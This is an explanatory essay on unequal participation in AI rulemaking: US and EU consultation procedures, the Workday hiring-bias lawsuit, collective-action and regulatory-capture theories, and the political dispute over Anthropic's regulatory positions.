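# Mismatch between who is harmed by AI and who can afford to shape its rules

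## How rules for AI are made and who can speak

Companies, trade associations, charities, researchers and private citizens advise governments in the United States and the European Union on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) by commenting on drafts, testifying before legislators and meeting officials. This takes time, money and usually some expertise. People who lose a job offer, a loan or a benefit because of an AI system are often scattered and short of money, and some never learn that software played a part. The firms that build and sell the systems employ permanent staff to track the rules and argue over them. Scholars, campaigners and companies disagree about how serious this mismatch is and how much it changes the rules.

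Derek Mobley and the software company Workday are on opposite sides of this mismatch. Mobley claims that Workday's screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He sued in 2023. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

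In April 2023, both of them could have answered the same government notice. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President, published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which put 34 questions to the public about audits and other ways of holding the makers and users of AI to account. Everyone had the same sixty days to respond. One question used hiring software as an example and asked how audits should handle a new tool with no historical data. An applicant in Mobley's position would have had to hear of the notice, which appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and then write an answer unpaid, between job applications.

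Workday already had staff who did this kind of work. Three months earlier, the company had responded to New York City's draft rule on automated hiring tools in its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023). It proposed its own definition of an independent auditor. It also asked the city to drop a test for bias against combinations of traits, such as race and sex together, and to let employers publish a summary of each audit instead of the selection rates for every group. It listed a senior director of public policy as its contact for questions. On June 26, two weeks after NTIA's deadline, Workday's global chief technology officer was due to sit on a webinar panel with Travis Hall, the official listed as the contact on NTIA's notice. Birbal announced the event to members of the HR Policy Association, an employers' group. The webinar was not lobbying, but few job applicants get that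 kind of introduction to an official.

### Stakes, capacity and proxies

A group's *stake* is what it stands to lose or gain from how people use AI and how governments regulate it. Its *organising capacity* is its ability to act politically on that stake, which depends on money, staff, members, expertise and access. A group can have a large stake and little organising capacity, or the reverse.

Workday has a *concentrated interest*, meaning a large gain or loss shared by a few parties, each with enough at stake to act. In slides for a task force of state legislators, Workday put its share of US job applications at nearly one in four, so a rule on hiring software would affect much of its business. Applicants have a *diffuse interest*, meaning a gain or loss spread over many people, each with little reason to act alone. One applicant's loss can still be large, as Mobley's complaint shows, but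 applicants do not know one another and seldom know what the software did. Workday's lawyers told the court that the proposed classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers over six years. More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case, Bot Mutiny reported, and in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group, saying there was no evidence that its AI had scored them.

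Much of what officials hear about such people comes from *proxy advocates*, organisations that speak for people who have not joined, chosen or paid them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023), an American civil rights coalition, answered NTIA's questions, as did the research institute Data & Society. *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023), the institute's submission, argued that nobody can expect the public to protect itself from such systems, and called for compulsory impact assessments and means of redress. Job applicants elected neither organisation. They may well agree with both, but they have no way to correct an advocate that gets their wishes wrong. A trade association's paying members can complain or leave. A union's members can do the same, but the union becomes a proxy when it speaks for workers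 in general.

### The American procedures

Any American can write to a member of Congress or a state legislator about a bill at no charge, though the legislator doesn't have to answer. Testifying is harder. Congressional committees choose their witnesses, and Workday was one at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and the workforce. Many state legislatures let anyone sign up to speak, but attending a weekday hearing in the state capital can mean losing a day's wages and driving a long way. Following a bill also means rereading it after each amendment, for months, which in practice is a job.

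One of the two main ways federal agencies ask for written views is a *request for information*, which an agency issues before proposing a binding rule, or without ever proposing one. NTIA's "request for comment" was one of these, and a "notice of inquiry" is much the same. The agency collects the replies in a *docket*, a public file usually kept on Regulations.gov. Anyone may reply for free.

Replying takes mostly time and know-how. NTIA let people skip questions, but asked them to number their answers and welcomed "specific actionable proposals, rationales, and relevant facts". It wanted to hear from the "policy, legal, business, academic, technical, and advocacy arenas", and a rejected job applicant would not easily fit any of these. It also warned that it would generally post comments unchanged, including any name and address the writer had put in, which might deter someone still looking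 for work from describing past rejections.

The agency also picks the subject. In February 2025 OSTP (2025), the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the public a little over five weeks to suggest priorities for a national AI Action Plan. That September OSTP (2025) allowed a month for comments on the narrower question of which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. A person with a complaint about an AI system has nothing to add to such a list, which a company with a compliance department can probably produce quickly. EPIC (2025), a privacy group and another proxy advocate, told the office to withdraw the question, objecting that it focused on speeding AI up and left out the harm that AI does.

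Officials do not have to answer any of these comments, but NTIA did more than was required. An employee read every comment, and officials also met "many interested parties", according to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). NTIA then made eight recommendations to the federal government, none of them binding on companies.

Few people outside the field hear of these calls. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared a later NTIA call with consultations on AI in Australia and Colombia. They found that none of the three governments had publicised its call widely or shown commenters what became of their views. They add that respondents tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital, though they offer this as background, not as a result of their own count.

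*Notice-and-comment rulemaking* requires more of the agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final text. Courts have taken this to mean that the agency must respond to significant comments, and they can strike down a rule if it does not. Filing is again free, but a comment has to raise a specific problem of fact or law to earn a response, and preparing one is expensive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued data and technical recommendations. Work of that standard can take a lawyer or an analyst weeks. Firms can split the bill through an association. Makers of business software do this through BSA,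 which responded to NTIA with its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*.

An agency that responds to a comment may still leave its rule unchanged. Tran and colleagues also describe Love's study of federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record that will survive in court. Even so, the commenter gets a written reason, while someone who answers a request for information may get no reply.

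Most federal AI dockets are nevertheless requests for information, because most of the agencies asking have no rule to propose. An agency can write binding rules only where Congress has given it the power, and Congress has passed no general AI law granting it. NTIA's job is to advise. Other requests have informed White House plans or voluntary frameworks, for which the 1946 Act does not require notice and comment. When Tran and colleagues selected AI dockets in which the government had responded, they counted guidance documents, white papers and reports as responses. Requests for information are also somewhat convenient for an administration, because it can gather views in a few weeks and nobody can sue over a comment it ignored. If an agency later decides to regulate, it has to open a new comment period, and people who commented the first time may need to write again.

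Officials also hold private meetings alongside all of these. Anyone may ask for one, but officials decide whom to see, so it helps to know which official is handling the draft and to have someone in Washington who can attend at short notice. Officials don't have to act on what visitors say. The White House office that reviews major rules publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders, but many other conversations leave little public record because federal lobbying reports do not list individual meetings.

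### The European procedures

The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. Outsiders could give their views before the European Commission proposed it, while the European Parliament and the member states amended it, and as officials and technical committees worked out the details.

The Commission usually begins with an open consultation, a questionnaire on its website that normally stays up for twelve weeks. Anyone in the world may answer, free of charge and in any official EU language. Much of it tends to be multiple choice, so this is the easiest stage at which to comment, but also the vaguest, because there is no legal text yet. Once the Commission has adopted a proposal, it takes feedback for another eight weeks and passes a summary to Parliament and the member states. By then a useful comment has to deal with legal drafting, and the proposed AI Act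 ran to more than a hundred pages. Companies active on both sides of the Atlantic can reuse their work. Workday, for example, linked to a submission on the Commission's AI Act page when it commented to the US standards agency NIST.

Under the EU treaties, the Commission must consult widely, and under its own guidelines it should report on what it heard. Neither gives commenters an individual right to a reply, and in that respect both kinds of consultation resemble an American request for information more than a rulemaking.

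Meetings matter most while Parliament and the member states are bargaining over amendments, because the final negotiations take place behind closed doors. Commissioners, their advisers and the Commission's managers may only meet lobbyists who have signed the Transparency Register, a public list with gaps. They and members of the European Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists. Registration is free, but an office in Brussels and staff who know which member is drafting which article cost money. Here too, officials can listen and do nothing.

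Since the Act passed, much of the argument has moved to little-known documents. One is the *code of practice* for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, which sets out how their makers can meet their duties under the Act. The Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite the makers to help draw up such a code, and lets charities, academics and other firms support the work. For the code that the Commission published in July 2025, outsiders applied to join, then commented on successive drafts over about nine months. Independent experts wrote the drafts and did not have to answer each comment. The makers also had separate workshops with those experts. Taking part was free, but it required someone who could assess, on a short deadline, a draft on a subject such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

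*Technical standards* take the most effort for an outsider to influence. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to be accurate and open to human oversight, and largely leaves standards to define what that means. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the matching duty in the Act, so the wording is worth a lot of money. Experts join the committees mainly through national standards bodies, many of which charge for membership, and the work takes years. Members of the public can usually comment on a nearly finished draft through their national body. The committee must consider the comments that national bodies submit, but a citizen must first persuade the national body to submit theirs.

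### What a record of participation can show

Dockets, lobbying reports and lists of meetings show who took part, what they asked for and sometimes how much they spent. These records alone cannot show whether any of it had influence. If a final rule matches what one group wanted, the officials may have held that view from the start, or several other groups may have asked for the same thing. A telephone call that nobody logged may have had more influence than the group's comment. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that such a match does not by itself prove *regulatory capture*, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

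Workday, for example, submitted a comment asking New York City to keep its revised definition of an automated hiring tool, which the company called "targeted in scope". City officials had written that definition before the comment arrived, so a final rule that kept it would have given Workday what it asked for but would not show whether the comment made any difference. The public had also commented on the earlier draft, and someone in that round may have prompted the revision. To find out, a researcher would have to compare each draft with the requests that preceded it, and preferably talk to the officials who did the redrafting.

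## The case that the people harmed are left out

People who don't comment on a proposed rule may still object to it, though officials may take their silence to mean that they don't. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a large group of people can share an interest, agree on what to do about it and still do nothing. If a campaign wins a better rule on hiring software, for example, every applicant benefits, including those who didn't help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Economists call this kind of benefit a collective good.

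Olson thought the problem grew with the size of the group. In a bigger group each member gets a smaller share of the gain, so any one member, or any handful, is less likely to find it worth paying for the whole effort. Bigger groups also cost more to organise. He called a group "latent" if it was so large that nobody would notice whether a particular member helped. His book closes with the groups he thought fitted the theory best, such as migrant farm workers and consumers, who had no lobby at all.

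### Why silence can make sense

The legal scholar Neil Komesar explained participation as a matter of costs and benefits, as Wagner (2010) recounts in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. For someone who cares only about their own gains and losses, the comparison comes down to a simple rule. Take part only if:

(change in the odds of winning) × (own stake) > cost of taking part

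Suppose a regulation would cost 10 million people $20 each, or $200 million in all, and earn one firm $50 million. Suppose also that any person or firm that acts can change the chance of its adoption by one percentage point. That change is worth $0.20 to a person, but finding the docket, reading the proposal and writing a comment takes perhaps $30 of effort. It is worth $500,000 to the firm, and a lobbyist costs $300,000. The firm hires the lobbyist and nobody else acts, although the public would lose four times what the firm would gain.

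The example overstates the public's influence, since one person's comment would rarely count for as much as a paid lobbyist's work. Even if commenting cost $1 instead of $30, it would still not be worth it. The 10 million people could hire a lobbyist for three cents each, and each would get an expected benefit of $0.20. But finding them all and collecting the money would cost far more than three cents each, and anyone who refused to pay would benefit just the same.

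The same arithmetic applies to large losses, such as losing a job, when nobody can tell in advance who will suffer them. If 5,000 of the 10 million people each lose $40,000 in wages, the total is still $200 million, and each person's expected loss beforehand is still $20. Afterwards those 5,000 people have a lot to complain about, but a new rule would mainly protect later applicants. Even someone who knew they would lose $40,000 might stay silent, because a single comment would be worth $0.40 to them if it shifted the odds by one in 100,000, which may still be optimistic.

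The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and benefits fall on a few parties or on many. Wagner describes Wilson's four types, and the table adds possible AI examples.

| Wilson's type | Who gains | Who pays | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | A few | Many | Shielding a model's maker from lawsuits by users |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Many | A few | Compulsory bias audits, paid for by vendors of hiring software |
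| Interest-group politics | A few | A few | Making AI developers pay publishers for training text |
| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | A tax-funded service that helps victims of AI scams |

Most proposals to protect people from AI systems count as entrepreneurial politics in this scheme. Wilson thought industry could easily dominate such cases unless someone acted as the public's "vicarious representative", which is roughly what a proxy advocate does. He was fairly hopeful that someone would, because when he wrote in 1980 taking part had become easier and environmental charities were multiplying. Wagner thinks Wilson underestimated how hard it is to keep up with a technical rule.

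E. E. Schattschneider, another political scientist, was more concerned with class. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he argued against the idea that competing pressure groups together speak for everyone, writing that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". He guessed that about 90 percent of people could not get into the pressure system. Olson's reasoning would apply equally to 10 million rich people and 10 million poor ones, but Schattschneider argued that money and education also affect who joins and runs such groups.

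### What AI adds

Olson's consumers could at least see the price of what they bought, but a rejected job applicant may get a two-line email that doesn't mention software. Someone who doesn't know that a system judged them will think they have no stake in the rules for it and won't look for a docket about it. In the Workday case, even the people who joined the lawsuit disagree with the company about whether its AI scored them.

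An applicant who knows that software was used in the decision still can't easily tell whether it changed the result. A biased score, a stronger candidate and a cancelled vacancy can all lead to the same rejection email. Bias tends to show up only when someone compares thousands of applications, and the employer and the vendor hold those records. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that software caused their rejection has reason to value a better rule at a tenth of what they lost.

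The firms also hold much of the technical evidence that officials need. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts, some of whom complained that companies would not say what data they had trained their models on. One said that companies claimed to have no information about working conditions at their data suppliers. A worker labelling data for such a supplier may know those conditions well but have no contact with a regulator in Washington. Groll and O'Halloran (2025) warn in *Delegation and Lobbying* that an agency short of expertise may in effect let the better-informed industry write its rules.

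### Regulatory capture and information capture

Unequal participation differs from regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad rules that officials devised on their own and good rules that companies persuaded them to adopt. Older theories, following the economist George Stigler, focused on established firms that use regulation to keep out rivals. Newer ones also cover firms that get regulation weakened, left unenforced or dropped.

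Wagner describes *information capture*, in which a party gains control over a regulatory decision through the volume and complexity of the information it supplies. Many accounts of capture involve something improper or at least cosy, such as an official who hopes for a job in the industry, but information capture can happen to honest officials.

Firms can wear out the other participants in a rulemaking by filing long, technical comments. Appeal courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs, but the law sets no limit on the length of comments on a proposed rule. A firm therefore loses little by raising every technical point it can think of, and each one may be useful in a later lawsuit. Agency staff have to work through all of these points, and so does any public-interest group that wants to reply. The group must also persuade its donors that a dispute over measurement methods is worth their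 money. Some groups give up halfway, which leaves the agency with a one-sided file and threats of litigation that come mostly from industry. Firms can have this effect without planning to, just by being thorough.

Wagner's evidence comes mainly from the Environmental Protection Agency. She and two colleagues found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15 percent of 90 standards for toxic air pollution over twenty years. This shows that technical rules get little attention, but it doesn't show that industry controlled them. The legal scholar Steven Croley looked at the same idea and found little or no support for it. He expected opponents to correct one-sided information, but they can do that only if they are still taking part.

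The theory also fits American AI policy less well than pollution policy. Most federal AI dockets are requests for information, where firms cannot threaten to sue. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone amount to information capture in AI. Europe's technical standards, which go through years of committee drafts, look more like the conditions Wagner describes.

### What experts and news reports describe

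Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Much of this influence happens in private. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, along with a current and a former congressional staffer. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and said which mattered most at the time.

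Agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or offering their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the rules. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. By the time regulators open a docket for public comment, this lobbying may already have settled which questions they will consider. If so, even a good comment from a job applicant comes too late to change those questions.

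Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Ten covered influence on academic research, often through funding or access to computing power, and nine covered companies withholding information or releasing only what flattered them. Seven interviewees thought officials deferred to executives' status, and seven pointed to influence on the media. Only one mentioned information overload, the tactic closest to Wagner's information capture.

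One interviewee recalled that Microsoft had hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the hire got Microsoft the second seat.

The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but not how much any channel changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and a list of channels drawn up in advance may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. They worried that industry would end up with weak rules or none.

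In a newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much darker conclusion from weaker evidence. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common involved shaping public debate, for example by playing down risks, and getting around existing law on matters such as privacy and copyright. They call on policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency, but say their study does not measure how much of it occurs.

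The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a collection that researchers had compiled because they were interested in capture, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters stories from a systematic search. Two team members read each article separately and at first picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, though they later resolved their differences by discussion. Some of the categories are also very broad. A government that repeats an industry's arguments counts as an instance, even if its ministers already believed them. Many of the 249 instances would need more evidence to count as capture under the stricter definition that Wei and colleagues use.

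### Groups that organise anyway

Olson thought that large groups could organise if their members received something that outsiders did not, which he called a selective incentive. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, offered its members clubhouses, companionship and group insurance. A by-product was a strong veterans' lobby in Congress, and any law it won gave the same benefits to veterans who had never joined. Olson thought that compulsion could also work, and that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

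Several groups that AI may harm are already organized. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, lists education, medicine, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten. People in these fields often belong to a union or professional association that they joined for other reasons, and it can take up the issue of AI without recruiting anyone. Job applicants and people who claim benefits rarely have a similar organization.

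One large loser can also be enough to fund the lobbying. If a company stood to lose $40 million from the invented regulation, raising the chance of stopping it by one percentage point would be worth $400,000, which is more than the lobbyist costs. The company would hire the lobbyist, and the 10 million people would benefit without paying. But they could rely on the company only while its interests matched theirs. An employer that buys hiring software, for example, may well object to the price but not to how the software ranks people.

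Charities are harder to explain with Olson's theory, because supporters of groups such as EPIC and the Leadership Conference get no obvious private reward from those groups' comments on AI. Olson admitted that his theory was not much use for such groups. He chose not to explain donations as buying a feeling of moral worth, because if every act counts as self-interest, no evidence could prove the theory wrong. He also noted that people vote and sign petitions because doing so takes too little effort for them to bother weighing it.

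These exceptions narrow the claim that the people harmed are always left out. They may well sign a petition, and a charity may speak for them while a subject is in the news. They are most likely to be missing from the long, technical and expensive stages of rule-making, where a charity has to justify years of work to its donors. This narrower claim is plausible, but Wagner's support for it comes from pollution rules, and someone would have to check it against the records on AI.

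People who accept Olson's logic can still disagree about the remedy. Dickinson (2026) cites Olson in *Law Proofing the Future* and concludes that legislators should pass fewer laws aimed at AI, because the largest technology firms would shape them. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as the right to sue for harm. As Komesar pointed out, courts have an advantage here because damages go to the person who brings the claim, so suing can be worth the trouble when commenting on a proposed rule is not. But people still need to know that they were harmed, and by whom, before they can sue.

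### Telling capture from agreement

Daniel Carpenter warns that an industry's liking a rule does not prove capture, and this applies even to the invented regulation. Suppose it had a 60 percent chance of passing and the firm's lobbyist raised this to 61 percent. If it passes, the public loses $200 million, and the firm has paid for influence and got what it wanted. But in about 60 of every 61 cases in which it passes, it would have passed anyway, so the lobbyist probably made no difference, even though hiring one was a sensible purchase for the firm.

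Wei and colleagues also require harm to the public interest, which is hard to establish in AI policy too. The experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the goals also included innovation and legal certainty, and a rule can serve one goal at the expense of another.

A lack of visible lobbying does not rule out capture either. Groll and O'Halloran built a mathematical model in which an agency proposes a rule and an industry that wants no regulation then decides how much to lobby against it. If *x* is the strictness the agency would prefer, *β* the burden each unit of lobbying puts on the agency, and *α* a measure of how expensive lobbying is for the industry, the final strictness is *x* − *β*/(2*α*), and never less than zero. With *x* at 10, *α* at 1 and *β* at 4, the final strictness is 8. If *β* rises to 20, it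 is zero. In that case the agency expects such a heavy burden that it proposes what the industry wants from the start, so the industry does not need to lobby it. The model is not evidence that any agency has behaved this way over AI, but if one did, disclosure reports would show no lobbying of that agency.

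## The case that the gap is smaller or runs the other way

Olson's theory explains why scattered people rarely lobby, but people who don't lobby may still get what they want. Some economists and political scientists think that voters, rival industries and officials' own judgement protect people who never organise. Other critics agree that money buys influence but think it often buys stricter rules. In their view, rules on AI mainly help large companies that can afford to comply, and wealthy donors pay for much of the campaigning for such rules. The strong forms of these two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if voters and rivals stop a company from buying weak rules, they should also stop it from buying strict rules that suit it.

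### Losers and voters

In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), the economist Gary Becker modelled policy as a contest between groups that gain and groups that pay. The result depends partly on each group's size and how efficiently it produces political pressure. It also depends on *deadweight cost*, the amount by which the losers' losses exceed the winners' gains. Becker predicted that as this cost rises, the winners push less and the losers push back more.

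The invented regulation that costs 10 million people $20 each and earns one firm $50 million has a deadweight cost of $150 million. A policy that gave the firm the same $50 million without waste would cost people only $5 each. The waste gives each of them four times as much reason to object but gives the firm no extra reason to lobby. Becker thought this kind of competition for political influence could explain why governments sometimes correct market failures as well as why they favour the powerful. But even $20 is too little to justify the effort of writing a comment, so his argument is more comforting for people who already have a way to apply pressure, such as a taxpayers' association.

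People who never lobby may still vote. *Legislators and Interest Groups* (Denzau and Munger, 1986) models legislators who want both votes and campaign contributions. Suppose a software company wants a weaker law on hiring tools. In one district, voters follow the subject, and a legislator who helped the company would need $500,000 of advertising to win back the lost votes. In the next district, nobody has heard of the law, and $20,000 would be enough. The company goes to the second legislator, whose help costs less. Denzau and Munger conclude that voters who care about a policy are in effect represented, even without organising.

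This protection has gaps. If enough legislators have indifferent voters, the company can put together a majority without the legislators who would cost more to win over. Voters also have to know about the policy. People who live near a planned data centre will almost certainly know, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them counts as indifferent in this model, however much they lost. Members of technical standards committees don't face voters at all.

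In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which looks like the result Denzau and Munger would expect on a subject voters had noticed. But organised groups also opposed the ban, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as its chief executive recalled in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). We can't tell from the vote alone whether senators were thinking of voters or of lobbyists.

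In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) argues that Olson's followers have misread history. He studied policy on consumers, retail, credit, medicines and farming in several countries, and found that weak interests won quite often. In his account, scattered groups find it harder to convince lawmakers that their aims are legitimate than to organise. They win legitimacy through what he calls "legitimacy coalitions" of activists, companies and regulators, who unite around a story about the public interest, such as protection from harm. He credits these coalitions with limiting industry's power over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States.

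Trumbull's cases show that scattered groups can win, but not how often they do. A coalition also needs partners with reasons of their own to join. Parents worried about chatbots have a story that politicians can easily repeat, and Meta already faces scrutiny from both parties in Congress over children's safety online, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Rejected job applicants would have a harder time, since few of them can say what the software did to them.

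### Rival industries and expert officials

Companies often want opposite things from a regulator. *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler's 1971 article, gives an example from the early 1930s. Railways wanted low weight limits for trucks, while farmers, who owned nearly a million trucks, wanted high ones. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of goods if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found higher limits where farms had more trucks, where railways made mostly long hauls that trucks could not yet match, and where the roads were better. He used road quality to indicate how much the public would worry about damage from heavy trucks, though he admitted that states might build better roads because trucks were useful there. These three factors accounted for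 about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

AI companies disagree with one another too. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recounts how large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that proposed safety duties for developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic was ambivalent about the bill and supported a milder successor a year later.

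Rivalry of this sort helps the public mostly by accident. Texas Politics' *Special Interest Theory and Group Competition*, a teaching text, notes that the average citizen has little part in the theory, which is about powerful groups fighting each other. On some subjects, those groups may not oppose each other. Vendors of hiring software and the employers who buy it both have reason to want lenient audits, and the only businesses that clearly gain from strict ones are auditors.

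Officials also have views of their own. ProMarket, an online publication about economics and politics, ran a reply to Stigler's article for its fiftieth anniversary. The reply's author denies that industry usually acquires regulation and argues that regulators' beliefs about whether a rule will do good overall nearly always matter a great deal. Researchers should therefore ask where regulators get those beliefs and which information they trust. If so, counting comments measures influence poorly. One charity with a sound study could outweigh fifty companies with a form letter, and an official who had read the research on hiring software might protect applicants without hearing from any of them.

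That matches what the former environmental regulators said they valued. But firms hold much of the evidence on AI, so an official who relies only on evidence may still hear mostly from them.

### Regulation as a favour to industry

Stigler thought that industries often want regulation. As a rule, he wrote, it is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He accepted that some rules hurt the industries they cover, but called these exceptional. An industry can use the government's coercive power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes (such as trucks for rail freight), or have officials fix prices.

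He argued that companies tend to prefer barriers against competitors over cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to claim a share of the cash. In his example, American limits on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies that it did not have to share. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start up since Congress created the board in 1938.

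Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Later economists have softened the claim. Sam Peltzman thinks a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies cope far better than small ones with the cost of proving that a medicine works. After Congress tightened bank rules in 2010, many smaller banks left the business.

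Both cases involve a fixed cost, which is about the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in audits and paperwork. One large developer competes with ten startups, and all eleven companies keep 10 percent of their sales as profit.

| | Large developer | Each startup |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Profit before the law | $1 billion | $1 million |
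| Cost of the law as a share of sales | 0.02% | 20% |
| Result after the law | $998 million profit | $1 million loss |

If all ten startups close and the large developer picks up half of their sales, it gains $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. After paying $2 million for compliance, it is $3 million better off than without the law. It is worse off only if it picks up less than a fifth of the startups' sales.

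An exemption for companies with sales under $500 million would reverse this. The startups would pay nothing and keep their customers, and the large developer would lose $2 million. A startup that later grew to the threshold would pay 0.4 percent of its sales.

Small firms also have more political influence than their share of sales would predict. Stigler noted that when the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest got 3.8 percent. He thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. Legislators who exempt small AI companies may be responding to the same pressure.

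### The dispute over Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, likewise argues that someone with so much money at stake in AI deserves some scepticism when he asks for regulation.

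The dispute resumed in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a podcast on which the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks said an agency for AI would work like the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences, with models waiting in line for approval while China went ahead.

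Many investors make a broader version of this case on behalf of "little tech", their name for startups. They argue that legislators write rules for the largest companies, and that a company of twenty people then has to follow them without a lawyer on staff. On this view, startups also have a large stake in the rules and little capacity to organise. That may be true of many founders, but unusually rich investors speak for them. A venture capital firm that owns part of a startup has a strong reason to argue for cheap compliance, and much less reason to speak for the people whom the startup's product harms.

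Anthropic's main answer is the kind of exemption in the example above. SB 53, the California law it supported in 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with yearly revenue below $500 million. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were customers. In a 2026 post archived by the newsletter The Code, he wrote that the company tries to make proposals that slow the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had earlier called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, an investor whose firm has a stake in Anthropic, also defended the company, according to Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies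 behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

The exemption is a good answer to the fixed-cost argument as it applies to SB 53, but it doesn't settle what would happen under a federal testing office, where a delay might hurt a small developer more than a fee. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power, though he blames the cost of computing, not regulation. Kahn thinks regulation is worth having even if it gives large firms some advantage. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules.

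Regulatory capture alone doesn't explain what has happened since then. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, by May 2026, the administration had moved towards having the Commerce Department review new models before release. Anthropic had asked for government testing, so Sacks could count this as a success for the company's strategy. But Axios reported that the same department imposed export controls on Anthropic the following month. The controls led to Anthropic's models going offline, which a company in control of its regulator would be unlikely to choose.

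### Who pays for AI safety groups

Charities that warn about AI face similar suspicions. Much of their money comes from donors linked to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, and many of whose members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, Wang (2026) accuses a network of philanthropies, research groups and political committees of a planned effort to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. The Trump administration has made similar attacks. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that the administration's critics say these attacks distract from the public's own growing worries about AI.

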